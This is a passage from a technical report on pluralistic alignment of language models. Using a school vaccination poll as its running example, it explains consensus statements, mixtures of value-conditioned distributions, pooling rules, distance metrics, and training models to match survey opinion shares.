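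The algorithm builds the slate one statement at a time. It searches for the statement for which the least satisfied of its n/k strongest supporters is as satisfied as possible. It then assigns those n/k people to the statement and repeats the search for the rest.

Suppose the school has 100 parents, wants five statements, and only a statement for a parent's own policy fully satisfies that parent. Each statement then represents 20 parents. Two statements go to supporters of A, one to supporters of B and one to supporters of C. The remaining ten supporters of A and ten of B share the fifth, which might be a compromise. The two statements for A could give different reasons, such as protecting classmates and avoiding school closures.

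The size of the slate determines which groups are protected. With five statements, a group needs 20 parents, so the supporters of C just qualify. With three, it needs 34, and only A has enough supporters. With one, a complaint is justified only if every parent joins it, so the guarantee does not protect minorities. A handful of parents whose children have a rare immune disorder would not qualify at any of these sizes. The guarantee also assumes that the language model finds the best statement at each step and predicts the ratings correctly.

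### Why agreement is not coverage

A statement can win wide support because it leaves out what people disagree about. Every parent might give a 9 to "Every pupil's health matters, and the school should listen to families", but it expresses none of the three policies, so its coverage is 0/3.

Bakker and colleagues give a real example, drawn at random from questions that had divided a group. Three people gave their views on whether to lower speed limits. One said yes, because slower driving would reduce pollution, save fuel and prevent deaths. Another would keep the higher limits but reduce some of the lower ones, such as the limit of 30 miles per hour in built-up areas. The third thought the limits were mainly fine.

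According to the system's statement, the current limits were appropriate, enforcement should be stricter, and people should be taught how speed affects fuel use and pollution. Two of the three people had wanted lower limits somewhere, but the statement included neither request, so someone who read only the statement would not know that anyone had answered yes. The statement did include the argument about pollution, but as a reason for education.

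The way researchers measure success encourages this. Tessler and colleagues asked participants, "do you personally agree with this statement?" A text that set out A, B and C fairly would probably do badly on that question, because every parent would find two policies in it that they reject. Training a system to maximise agreement therefore rewards it for removing the disagreement that an Overton-pluralistic answer should preserve. In OvertonBench, by contrast, participants rate how well an answer represents their own view, so a parent can give a high rating even if the text also presents other views.

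Wu and Bodhwani make the same distinction for systems that aim to help the worst-off group. Broad agreement and a better result for that group can both be worthwhile, but neither ensures that the full range of views survives. They recommend reporting any change in coverage alongside the gain in welfare.

The difference matters most when somebody acts on the statement. Bakker and colleagues warn that others could present a consensus statement as unanimous, or use it to justify actions the group never supported. If the school adopts R2, it could publish it with the ratings from all three groups and a separate summary of A, B and C. Parents would then know that R2 was a compromise and that half of them had preferred R1.

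## Mixing conditioned answers into a population distribution

A school may want to forecast how its parents would answer before it runs a survey. For this it needs proportions, which neither a summary nor a single chosen statement provides. The mixture introduced earlier estimates them as a weighted average of the distributions that the combining model gives after reading each value-conditioned response:

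d = w₁d₁ + … + wₖdₖ.

Suppose a neighbouring school asks the same question about vaccination. Half of its parents put protecting others first, 30% put personal autonomy first, and 20% care most about special cases. With invented probabilities, the mixture is:

| The combining model has read | Weight | A (require) | B (with exemptions) | C (no requirement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting others | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
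| Personal autonomy | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Care for special cases | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Mixture | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.285 | 0.225 |

If a survey then finds that 55% of the parents choose A, 25% B and 20% C, the total variation distance between forecast and survey is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ × (0.06 + 0.035 + 0.025) = 0.06, so the forecast puts 6% of the parents under the wrong answer. Equal weights would give (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), which is 0.15 from the survey.

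### What the weights assume

If every parent belongs to exactly one group, A's share among all parents is the sum of its share in each group multiplied by that group's relative size. The mixture formula computes the same sum, so it gives the right answer if the groups cover everyone without overlapping, the weights equal the groups' relative sizes, and each distribution matches what its group would say. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, calls the last assumption strong and difficult to test.

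Groups often overlap, and Wu and Bodhwani warn that one can't simply put overlapping groups into the formula. Suppose a school has 100 parents, of whom 60 are religious and 60 are under 40. Thirty are both and ten are neither. C appeals to 15 of the 30 who are both, 3 of the 30 who are only religious, 3 of the 30 who are only under 40, and none of the rest, so 21% of all parents choose it. But 18 of the 60 parents in each group choose C, so any mixture of the two groups gives 30%. To get 21%, the designer would have to split the parents into the four groups that don't overlap.

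Values are harder to weight than ages or religions because many parents care about both autonomy and protecting others, and no census records which value people put first. The school could ask parents which consideration matters most to them, but it could also ask them about the policy directly. Asking about values is worth doing only if the same weights can be used for many questions, and a parent who puts autonomy first on vaccines may not do so on road safety.

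The experiments in *Modular Pluralism* gave all the community models equal weight by default, rather than weighting them by population share. The total weight of each view then depends on how the designer divides up the views, so equal weighting is not neutral. If the system includes two copies of the response about protecting others, A rises from 0.40 to 0.50, although no parent has changed their mind. Near-duplicates have much the same effect, and a set of personas can easily contain several that argue from health.

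The duplicate also happens to bring the forecast to (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), which is 0.05 from the survey and closer than the forecast made with the population weights. A good score on one question is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right.

### Averaging or multiplying

Another rule multiplies the distributions instead of adding them:

d(y) ∝ d₁(y)^w₁ × … × dₖ(y)^wₖ.

Statisticians call this the *logarithmic pool* and call the weighted average the *linear pool*. With weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the logarithmic pool gives about (0.49, 0.34, 0.17). C drops from 22.5% to 17% because a single low probability lowers a product more than it lowers an average.

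The linear and logarithmic pools both come from research on combining experts' opinions. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) review this work in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* and find no rule that everybody accepts, since the best choice depends on the application. Both pools preserve unanimity, so if all the distributions are the same, the combined distribution is identical to them. The two pools behave differently when the list of answers changes.

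Suppose the school only wants to know how many parents would accept some kind of requirement, so it merges answers A and B. The linear pool gives 77.5% whether the school merges them before or after pooling. The logarithmic pool gives 86% if the school merges them before pooling and 83% if it merges them after, so its forecast depends on how finely the questionnaire divides the answers.

Suppose a new law rules out exemptions, so B disappears. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains that the logarithmic pool keeps the same ratio between the remaining answers whether the system removes B before or after pooling. In the example, A gets 74% either way. The linear pool gives A 69% if the system removes B after pooling and 66% if it removes B from each distribution first. *External Bayesianity* extends this property to new evidence that makes any answer more or less likely. According to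 *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula can both have external Bayesianity and handle merged answers consistently.

For a population, the linear pool's inconsistency is harmless because its two figures measure different things. The 69% is A's share among the parents who originally chose A or C. The 66% is A's share among all parents if those who chose B switch to A and C in the same proportions as the rest of their group.

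The logarithmic pool makes more sense for experts who are estimating one unknown fact, where one expert's strong evidence against an answer should count heavily. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of pooling (0.001, 0.999) and (0.5, 0.5) with equal weights, which yields about (0.03, 0.97). But if half the parents almost never choose C and the other half choose it half the time, then about a quarter of all parents' choices are C, not 3%. A single distribution with a zero for C would also remove C from the logarithmic pool, however many other parents wanted it. The linear pool is therefore the right rule for estimating shares, provided its assumptions hold.

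### Measuring the distance from the population

For a forecast P and a survey Q, the total variation distance is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where the sum runs over the answers y. The Jensen–Shannon distance compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = √[½ Σ P(y) log₂(P(y)/M(y)) + ½ Σ Q(y) log₂(Q(y)/M(y))].

Both distances run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Some papers use natural logarithms, which make the same Jensen–Shannon distance 17% smaller, and others report its square, the divergence. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to state which version they use.

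The *Wasserstein distance* is for answers that have an order, such as a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". It measures how far one would have to move probability along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If F_P(j) is the total probability that P gives to the first j of n answers, then

W(P, Q) = |F_P(1) − F_Q(1)| + … + |F_P(n−1) − F_Q(n−1)|.

A, B and C run from the strictest policy to the loosest, so all three distances apply to the forecasts for the neighbouring school:

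| Forecast | A | B | C | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population weights | 0.49 | 0.285 | 0.225 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.085 |
| Equal weights | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Equal weights, first response twice | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The choice of distance matters more in other cases. A forecast that wrongly moves 10% of the parents from A to B has a total variation distance of 0.10, and so does one that moves them from A to C. The Wasserstein distance is 0.10 for the first but 0.20 for the second, because C is two steps from A. Jo uses the Wasserstein distance for opinion questions with answers on a scale. Jo uses total variation for quiz show answers, such as things people read besides books, because magazines and road signs have no natural order.

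**Missing answers.** A prediction can be close to a group's distribution and still omit one of its answers. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a group splits (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the model predicts (0.7, 0.3, 0.0). The total variation distance is only 0.10, but the model assigns zero probability to an answer that 10% of the group chooses. A prediction of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has the same total variation distance and keeps every answer. The Jensen–Shannon distance separates the two predictions, at 0.24 and 0.10 respectively. But if only 2% of the group chose the missing answer, dropping it would also give a Jensen–Shannon distance of about 0.10, the same as the prediction that kept every answer. It is safer to report dropped answers separately.

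**Flat forecasts.** A model can also score well on a place it knows nothing about. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the opinions of an open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, with surveys from 66 countries and regions, using a score based on the Wasserstein distance. Mongolia was the second-closest match, about level with the United States, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text and the prompt named no country. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly over the options, and a flat forecast, which gives every option about the same probability, scores well wherever answers are spread that way.

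Errors about different groups can cancel completely. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, in which 80% and 20% of people choose an answer. If the model predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second, its total is still 50%, so the distance for the whole population is 0, but the distance for each group is 0.6. This is a particular risk for mixtures, because a researcher who compares only the final mixture with a national survey does not check the predictions for each group.

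### Reading a distribution off a model

All of this assumes that one can find out what distribution a model has. There are several ways to do so, and they give very different results:

- *Token probabilities.* The researcher reads the probability that the model assigns to each answer letter as its next word. *Modular Pluralism* does this.
- *Repeated samples.* The model answers the question many times, and the researcher counts the answers.
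- *Stated percentages.* The model writes out its estimate, for example "A: 55%, B: 25%, C: 20%".

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) first tested models on a biased coin, telling them how often it lands on heads and asking for a flip. The models' token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the rate they had been given. The percentages they stated were much closer, as were the results when they wrote 30 flips in a row.

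They then asked five models to answer as groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a given country. The questions covered politics, global issues and which books people would read. These are the average total variation distances from the groups' real answers:

| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in a row | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
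| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option the same probability would have produced a distance of 0.363, smaller than the token probabilities gave. The token probabilities were concentrated almost entirely on one or two options, as expected after the training described at the start of this report. Rescaling them to be less extreme reduced GPT-4's distance to 0.273 but Llama's only to 0.469.

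Part of the gap between the first two columns is sampling error, since even 30 perfect draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. If that error were independent of the error in the stated percentages, the two combined would give GPT-4 a score of about 0.26 and Claude Opus about 0.25. Sampling error would then explain roughly half of GPT-4's gap but much less of Claude's. Meister and colleagues conclude that models can describe a distribution better than they can sample from it.

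The researchers also asked people to guess the same groups' answers on two of the three question sets. People scored 0.250, and GPT-4 scored 0.204 when it stated percentages. The researchers do not find this encouraging, because people are known to be poor judges of what their political opponents think.

Later work supports asking chat models to state percentages. In *SimBench* (2025), stated percentages did better than token probabilities for every chat model tested. Repeated sampling can do even worse than token probabilities. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B 300 times to name a destination for travellers flying from Indianapolis and got only two different cities, while a single request for a full distribution covered 35. Small samples also make the estimates coarse. One method in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*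 (2025) draws five answers, so every estimated share has to be a multiple of 20%.

The same choice arises when a system mixes personas. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) compares averaging the percentages that each persona states with counting each persona's single answer. In the neighbouring school's case, the top answers in the three responses would be A, C and B. Counting these with the population weights gives (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), at a distance of 0.10 from the survey instead of 0.06, because counting single answers discards the disagreement within each group.

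However, a model that states the right percentages does not necessarily answer in those proportions. Liu and colleagues asked three open models to answer as people from different countries. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. Stated percentages and token probabilities were about equally good at identifying a country's most popular answer, so stated percentages were better mainly at predicting the spread of answers.

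Sorensen and colleagues define distributional pluralism by how often a model gives each answer, so a chatbot that correctly states a 55/25/20 split but always answers A does not meet the definition. For simulations, Meister and colleagues suggest having the model state the percentages and using an ordinary random number generator to draw answers from them.

Liu and colleagues instead mix the model's stated percentages with its token probabilities, using just enough of the token probabilities to preserve the model's own top answer. Across six models, this raised agreement with that answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also increased the total variation distance from real opinion, from 0.288 to 0.338. The mix is therefore useful for describing what a model will do, but the stated percentages alone are better for forecasting a population.

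### Demographic Pluralism

The most detailed attempt to mix answers according to a population's make-up is by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*. Their system uses public statistics about who lives in a country but no survey answers. It works in three stages:

1. **Groups.** The system always divides people by age and gender. A language model decides whether education, religion and ethnicity are also relevant to the question. The system then forms every combination and estimates its size by multiplying the shares. For example, if 50% of a country is female and 30% has a degree, it assumes that 15% are women with degrees. It removes combinations that the statistics or a language model rule out, and rescales the rest to sum to one.
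2. **Perspectives.** For each group, a model invents a typical person and then several different views that someone like that might hold. An average question has 32 groups and 88 perspectives.
3. **Distributions.** A model reads each perspective and gives the answers probabilities. The system averages the perspectives within each group equally, and then mixes the groups.

Multiplying the shares can give a very inaccurate estimate of a group's size when attributes are related. If half of a country belongs to one ethnic group and the same half belongs to one religion, the combined group is 50% of the population, but the system would start from an estimate of 25%.

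Wu and colleagues tried three sets of weights for the groups: the estimated sizes, equal weights, and "inverse" weights, which favour small groups. With n groups, a group of size wᵢ has an inverse weight of (1 − wᵢ)/(n − 1), so sizes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would become 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40. They tested the system on 28,763 combinations of a country and a survey question. The average Jensen–Shannon distances were:

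| Model that gives the probabilities | Told only the country | *Modular Pluralism* | Groups weighted by size | Groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.288 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.275 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.275 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.284 | 0.276 |

The system beat *Modular Pluralism* with every model and also on a set of health questions. The gains were largest on questions where no answer had more than 60% support, because the other methods tended to concentrate their probability on one option.

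Equal weights did slightly better than weighting groups by their estimated sizes. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be less accurate for larger groups, so weighting by size gave more influence to the worse predictions. They don't know why large groups are harder to predict, and they don't recommend equal weights as a general rule. The inverse weights scored almost exactly the same as equal ones, as expected, because subtracting each group's size from 1 gives nearly equal weights when there are about 30 groups.

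Equal weights also change how much influence different parts of the population have. In the paper's example of a question for Belgians, the system keeps 29 groups, 13 of which consist of people aged 65 or over. Equal weights therefore give older people 45% of the influence, although the system estimates that they make up only 24% of the population. Splitting people under 65 into several age bands would reverse this, even if Belgian opinion stayed the same. The distances in the table differ by at most 0.008, which is a small gain for weights that no longer represent the population's make-up.

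To check whether group errors were cancelling in the national totals, the researchers reconstructed the real answers of 79% of the groups from survey records. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance from the real answers was 0.267 for groups and 0.211 for countries. Some errors probably do cancel, although the groups' survey results are also noisier because fewer people answered. Using several perspectives per group instead of one reduced the distance by 30% for groups and 33% for countries, so most of that improvement did not come from errors cancelling.

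It is less clear whether the invented perspectives represent real differences of opinion. The system reads token probabilities, which are usually too concentrated, and averaging many of them spreads out the result regardless of what the perspectives contain. The researchers also used a temperature of 0.1, which would have turned a 60/40 split into 98/2 if it applied to the probabilities themselves. Each prediction would then have been little more than a single vote, and an average of 88 votes can approximate a distribution much better than an average of the six in *Modular Pluralism*.

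In the paper's own tests, removing the demographic information while keeping the variety of views generally made the results worse, which partly answers this worry. But the paper doesn't compare the system with simply asking the same models for percentages, which would be the strongest low-compute alternative.

### Mixtures with shared errors

In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models and found little benefit from mixing. Averaging the answers of 16 personas did not consistently beat asking the model directly for the share of people who would choose each option.

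They measure a forecast by the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate. If V is the average of Σ q(1 − q), where q is the share of people who choose an answer, and G is the average squared error of the forecast, then the forecast is worth

r = V/G respondents.

For the neighbouring school's survey, V is 0.595. The mixture with population weights has a squared error of 0.06² + 0.035² + 0.025² = 0.00545. If its errors were typically that size, it would be worth 109 parents, while the mixture with equal weights would be worth 17. Real models do worse than the invented mixture with population weights. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained, 16 models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents each.

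Bang and colleagues combined all 16 models with the best possible weights. The result was worth 50 respondents, barely more than the best model alone. Combining two equally good forecasts whose errors have a correlation of ρ makes the result worth 2/(1 + ρ) times as many respondents as either forecast alone. This doubles the number if the errors are uncorrelated, but adds only 11% at ρ = 0.8. The models' errors overlapped heavily. On an older set of surveys, when the best model was wrong by more than five percentage points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. A designer who gets conditioned distributions from several models should therefore not expect the models' errors to average out, or treat agreement between the models as a sign of accuracy.

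The same overlap can help with subgroups if the real overall result is known. Suppose a survey finds that 55% of all parents choose A, while the model predicts 45% for all parents and 35% for religious parents. If both predictions are too low by the same amount, adding the predicted gap between the two groups to the real overall result gives the correct figure for religious parents: 0.55 + (0.35 − 0.45) = 0.45. In Bang and colleagues' tests on weekly American polls, this correction made the best model's predictions worth the answers of 116 subgroup members, up from 27. Putting the overall result in the prompt raised that number to 163.

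The correction works only for errors that the group and the total share. In the example of the two reversed groups, the model's total is already correct, so the correction changes nothing and both groups stay reversed. Only answers from the groups themselves would reveal that mistake.

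## Training a model to match a population's answers

A mixture leaves the language model unchanged and uses weights to correct its output. The alternative is to train the model until it gives each answer as often as the population does. In a 2024 position paper, Sorensen and colleagues suggested training on survey data, but were unsure whether the result would carry over to new questions. Any such training also has to undo or avoid the effects of ordinary preference training on a model's answers.

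### How preference training narrows the answers

Before alignment training, a language model learns to predict text that people wrote. If 30% of the people who answer a question online choose B, the model minimises its prediction error by giving B a probability of about 30%. This stage therefore tends to preserve the share of people who give each answer. Preference training does not tend to preserve these shares, because it favours the answers that score highest.

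Sorensen and colleagues' comparison of older models, mentioned earlier, shows the size of the effect. These are the Jensen–Shannon distances from Americans' answers to survey questions and from people's answers to a personality test:

| Model | Survey, before alignment | Survey, after | Personality test, before | Personality test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
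| LLaMA2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The one exception, GPT-3 on the personality test, is hard to interpret because OpenAI no longer offered the original models and the researchers could not confirm how it had trained the replacements.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on seven datasets. The instruction-tuned version was further from the target distribution in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on a task about random draws from an urn.

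They also showed the models several answers from one source, such as a person's earlier survey responses, and had them predict the next one. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. On general tests of knowledge and ability, where each question has a right answer, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The instruction-tuned models could still learn from examples but had become worse at adapting to a particular person or group. These tests measure the answers a model gives, not the percentages it states.

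Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that needs no separate reward model, makes the cause easy to see. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, its loss is −ln σ(m), where

m = β × [ln(π(y_c) / π_ref(y_c)) − ln(π(y_r) / π_ref(y_r))].

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, and σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B. The average loss is lowest when σ(m) for A over B is 0.6, so m = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. But m includes the factor β. If β is 0.1, the model's log-odds have to shift by 4.1, which multiplies the odds by about 58. A model that began with no preference will then answer A 98% of the time. DPO has matched the raters' 60% in σ(m), which users never see, rather than in the model's answers. The RLHF formula that Slocum and colleagues derived shows the same amplification.

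In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) found that as DPO training proceeded on two small models, the margin between chosen and rejected responses grew for the most common opinions but was negative and kept falling for the least common ones.

### Why a single score loses information

Reducing the amplification would make the model less extreme, but the reward model's ranking of answers could still be wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, or average win rate. Their result covers any *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's ratings but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is.

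*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can fail to rank first an option that beats every other head-to-head. Suppose two in every hundred of the school's parents switch from B to A, making the split 52/28/20. As before, those who choose A or C put B second, and those who choose B put A last. A now beats B and C by 52 to 48 each, so its Borda count is 52%. B loses to A but beats C by 80 to 20, so its count is 64%. The reward model ranks B first, although most parents prefer A to either alternative.

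Raters who understand this have a reason to lie. If 30 of the 52 supporters of A said they preferred C to B, B would beat C in only 50% of comparisons. B's Borda count would then fall to 49%, and A would win.

Comparisons also don't measure how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model ranks answers by their average benefit if the variation between people follows the same pattern for every answer. Without such an assumption, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover that ranking.

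Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on data that combined helpfulness and harmlessness ratings without labeling which was which. In one version of the method, the responses explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when the researchers trained on each set alone. A developer can therefore use the method to detect that raters disagree for reasons missing from the model's input, but it doesn't determine how often the model should answer A, B or C.

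### Training on survey percentages

If a survey has already measured how often people give each answer, a developer can train on those shares directly. Let P(y) be the share of people who choose answer y and Q(y) the probability the model gives it. The *cross-entropy* loss is

L = −Σ P(y) ln Q(y).

For the parents' 50/30/20 split, a model that matches it exactly has a loss of 1.03. A model that gives each answer equal probability has a loss of 1.10, and the model that answers A 99.4% of the time has a loss of 3.4, mostly because it gives B and C so little probability.

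No forecast can do better than the matching one. The loss is the sum of two parts:

L = −Σ P(y) ln P(y) + Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)).

Training can't change the first part, which depends only on the survey. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of P from Q. Because ln z is never more than z − 1,

Σ P(y) ln(Q(y)/P(y)) ≤ Σ P(y) × (Q(y)/P(y) − 1) = Σ Q(y) − Σ P(y) = 0.

The divergence is the negative of the left-hand side, so it is never below zero. It equals zero only when Q and P are the same.

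Some methods swap P and Q in the divergence, including the first training stage in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025). The swapped version is also lowest when P and Q match, but it penalizes omitted answers less. Suppose a model answers A 62.5% of the time, B 37.5% and C never. The usual divergence is infinite, while the swapped one is 0.22. The usual direction is therefore safer for a system meant to preserve minority answers.

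Jo trained a small Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, using cross-entropy on 70% of the questions in OpinionQA. The mean Wasserstein distances from Americans' answers were:

| Method | Questions scored | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | All | 0.22 |
| One temperature for every question | All | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned model | New questions only | 0.13 |
| Best temperature for each question | All | 0.11 |

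Changing the temperature makes a distribution flatter or sharper but cannot change which answer is most likely. Using a single temperature achieved 0.05 of the 0.09 improvement, so more than half of the benefit of fine-tuning may come from making the model less certain. The rest suggests that the model also learned something about which answers people prefer. The last method, which chooses a temperature for each question, is useful only as a comparison because it requires knowing the survey result.

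### New topics, surveys and groups

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, ran a much larger test. They built a dataset called SubPOP, whose training part has 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's panel of Americans, with separate results for 22 groups such as Democrats or people in the South. Each training example gives the model a question and a group, and the target is that group's distribution. They tested the trained models on OpinionQA, which comes from the same panel but covers other topics, and on the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different organisation runs. The average Wasserstein distances were:

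| | OpinionQA | GSS |
|---|---|---|
| Flat forecast | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-3-70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-2-7B after training | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3-70B after training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Sampling error in the surveys | 0.031 | 0.033 |

On OpinionQA, training reduced the distance from the survey results by 32% to 40% compared with the best prompt for the same model. The paper's summary gives the upper figure as 46%, but its published averages do not support that. The improvement was about as large on the GSS, so the models had not simply learned the habits of one polling organisation. The best trained model's distance from the survey results was still three times what sampling error alone would produce.

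The models also improved for groups that were not in the training data. For each group, Suh and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the prompted model's error and sampling error was closed by training. With Llama-2-7B, training closed an average of 47% of the gap for groups in the training data and 43% for new ones. The training data included no age groups, yet training closed 38% to 55% of the gap for each of the four age groups.

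The researchers checked whether the model had learned how groups differ or had only moved closer to Americans in general, which could also improve every group's score. They compared each education group's real answers with the model's predictions for the other education groups. People's answers differ more the further apart their levels of education are. Unlike the original model, the trained model reproduced this pattern, although it had trained on only two of the six levels. This is good evidence that it was using the group's name. The researchers also scored each group separately, so errors for different groups could not cancel out and make the model look more accurate, a problem that Wu and Bodhwani warn of.

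Jo tested transfer between topics by training a model on one of eight subjects at a time. In almost every case, the model also improved on the other seven. The largest gains were on questions about trust in institutions after training on politics or COVID-19, which makes sense because people's views on these subjects are related. But Jo compared these models only with the original one, which is overconfident on nearly every topic. Training on any topic could therefore help by spreading probability more evenly across the answer options, so the smaller gains may not come from any transfer of opinions.

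More training data should help, but slowly. With a quarter of the SubPOP training data, the models achieved 72% to 78% of the full improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions, to reduce its distance from 0.096 to 0.07. Both studies relied on American surveys, so it is unclear whether a model trained in one country would predict opinion in another. Old survey results also become less useful as opinion changes.

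### Correcting a model with a few surveys

A school with a few past surveys can't train a model this way, but it could correct the model's forecasts afterwards. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* does this with a regression. In the paper's example, a model predicts that the four answers to a question will get shares of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0), and the actual shares are (0.25, 0.5, 0.1, 0.15). Each predicted share is paired with the actual share for the same answer, such as 0.6 with 0.25, so this question gives four training pairs. The method fits the regression to such pairs, uses it to adjust each share in a new forecast, and rescales the results to sum to one.

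On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the correction raised the average score from 64 to 85 when the models answered repeatedly and from 80 to 85 when they stated percentages. Between one and ten survey results were often enough.

These gains are less impressive than they look. The regression's only input is the predicted share, so it makes the same correction to both answers at 0.2, even though people chose one of them five times as often as the other. It can correct overconfidence, but it can't identify which of those two answers is more popular. In the tests on World Values Survey questions without group labels, nine of the 15 combinations of a model and a way of reading its distribution had the same corrected score, 80.3. The regression was probably giving every answer an equal share, regardless of the model's predictions. Each test used only a tenth of the questions, about four for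 that survey.

The correction helped most where the models had scored lowest. The average score for Central Africa rose from 70 to 81, while the score for Australia and New Zealand fell from 86 to 83. The correction changed nothing for Claude 3.5, whose stated percentages already scored 91.7 on American opinion questions.

### From percentages to written answers

The training described so far uses multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter. Jo also trained a model on open-ended questions from the quiz show *Family Feud*, each answered by 100 people. Since an answer can span several tokens, Jo arranged the possible answers in a tree. The target for the first token is the share of people whose answer begins with it. The target for each later token is its share among the people whose answers match up to that point. The loss adds the cross-entropies at all these branches and gives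 the first token extra weight.

On new questions, the average total variation distance fell only from 0.74 to 0.67. The share of questions for which the model produced none of the human answers fell from about 30% to 20%. Training also damaged the model's writing. The trained model ended about one in three short stories early and told the set-up of a joke without the punchline, probably because it had learned to stop after a few words. The model trained on OpinionQA kept its ability to write, but did worse on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

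Yao and colleagues separate the opinion from the writing. Their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), trains a model to state a belief b first and then write a response y that expresses it:

P(y | x) = Σ P(b | x) × P(y | b, x),

where the sum runs over the possible beliefs. One part of the loss brings the probabilities of the beliefs close to the group's shares, much as in survey training. The other part is the DPO loss, except that each comparison comes with the belief of the person who made it. Suppose one parent prefers a statement in favour of the requirement and another prefers a statement against it. In ordinary DPO, these two comparisons contradict each other. In GDPO, the first applies only when the model has stated belief A and the second only when it has stated belief C.

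Yao and colleagues tested GDPO on conversations that GPT-3.5 had written from international survey questions. With Pythia, a model of 2.8 billion parameters, the Jensen–Shannon distances between the stated beliefs and the survey results were:

| Country | Imitating the preferred responses | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
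| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

The written responses were much less reliable. GPT-4o judged that only 57% to 59% of them contained the belief the model had just stated. The other two methods did worse, but the opinions a user would read could still be distributed quite differently from the beliefs in the table. A larger model might follow its stated belief more often. GDPO also needs a separate model for each group, and its training data must label each preference with a belief, which most preference datasets don't do.

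### Pairwise calibrated rewards

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses only comparisons, with no information about who made them or why. It replaces the single reward model with several reward functions r₁, …, rₖ, whose weights α₁, …, αₖ sum to one. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score the first response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. The calibration error is the average squared difference between that weight and that share.

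In the school's original 50/30/20 split, half of the parents prefer A to B, half prefer A to C, and 80% prefer B to C. If the three pairs count equally, some possible sets of reward functions give:

| Reward functions and weights | A over B | A over C | B over C | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B > A > C (1.0) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| A > B > C (0.5), B > C > A (0.5) | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.013 |
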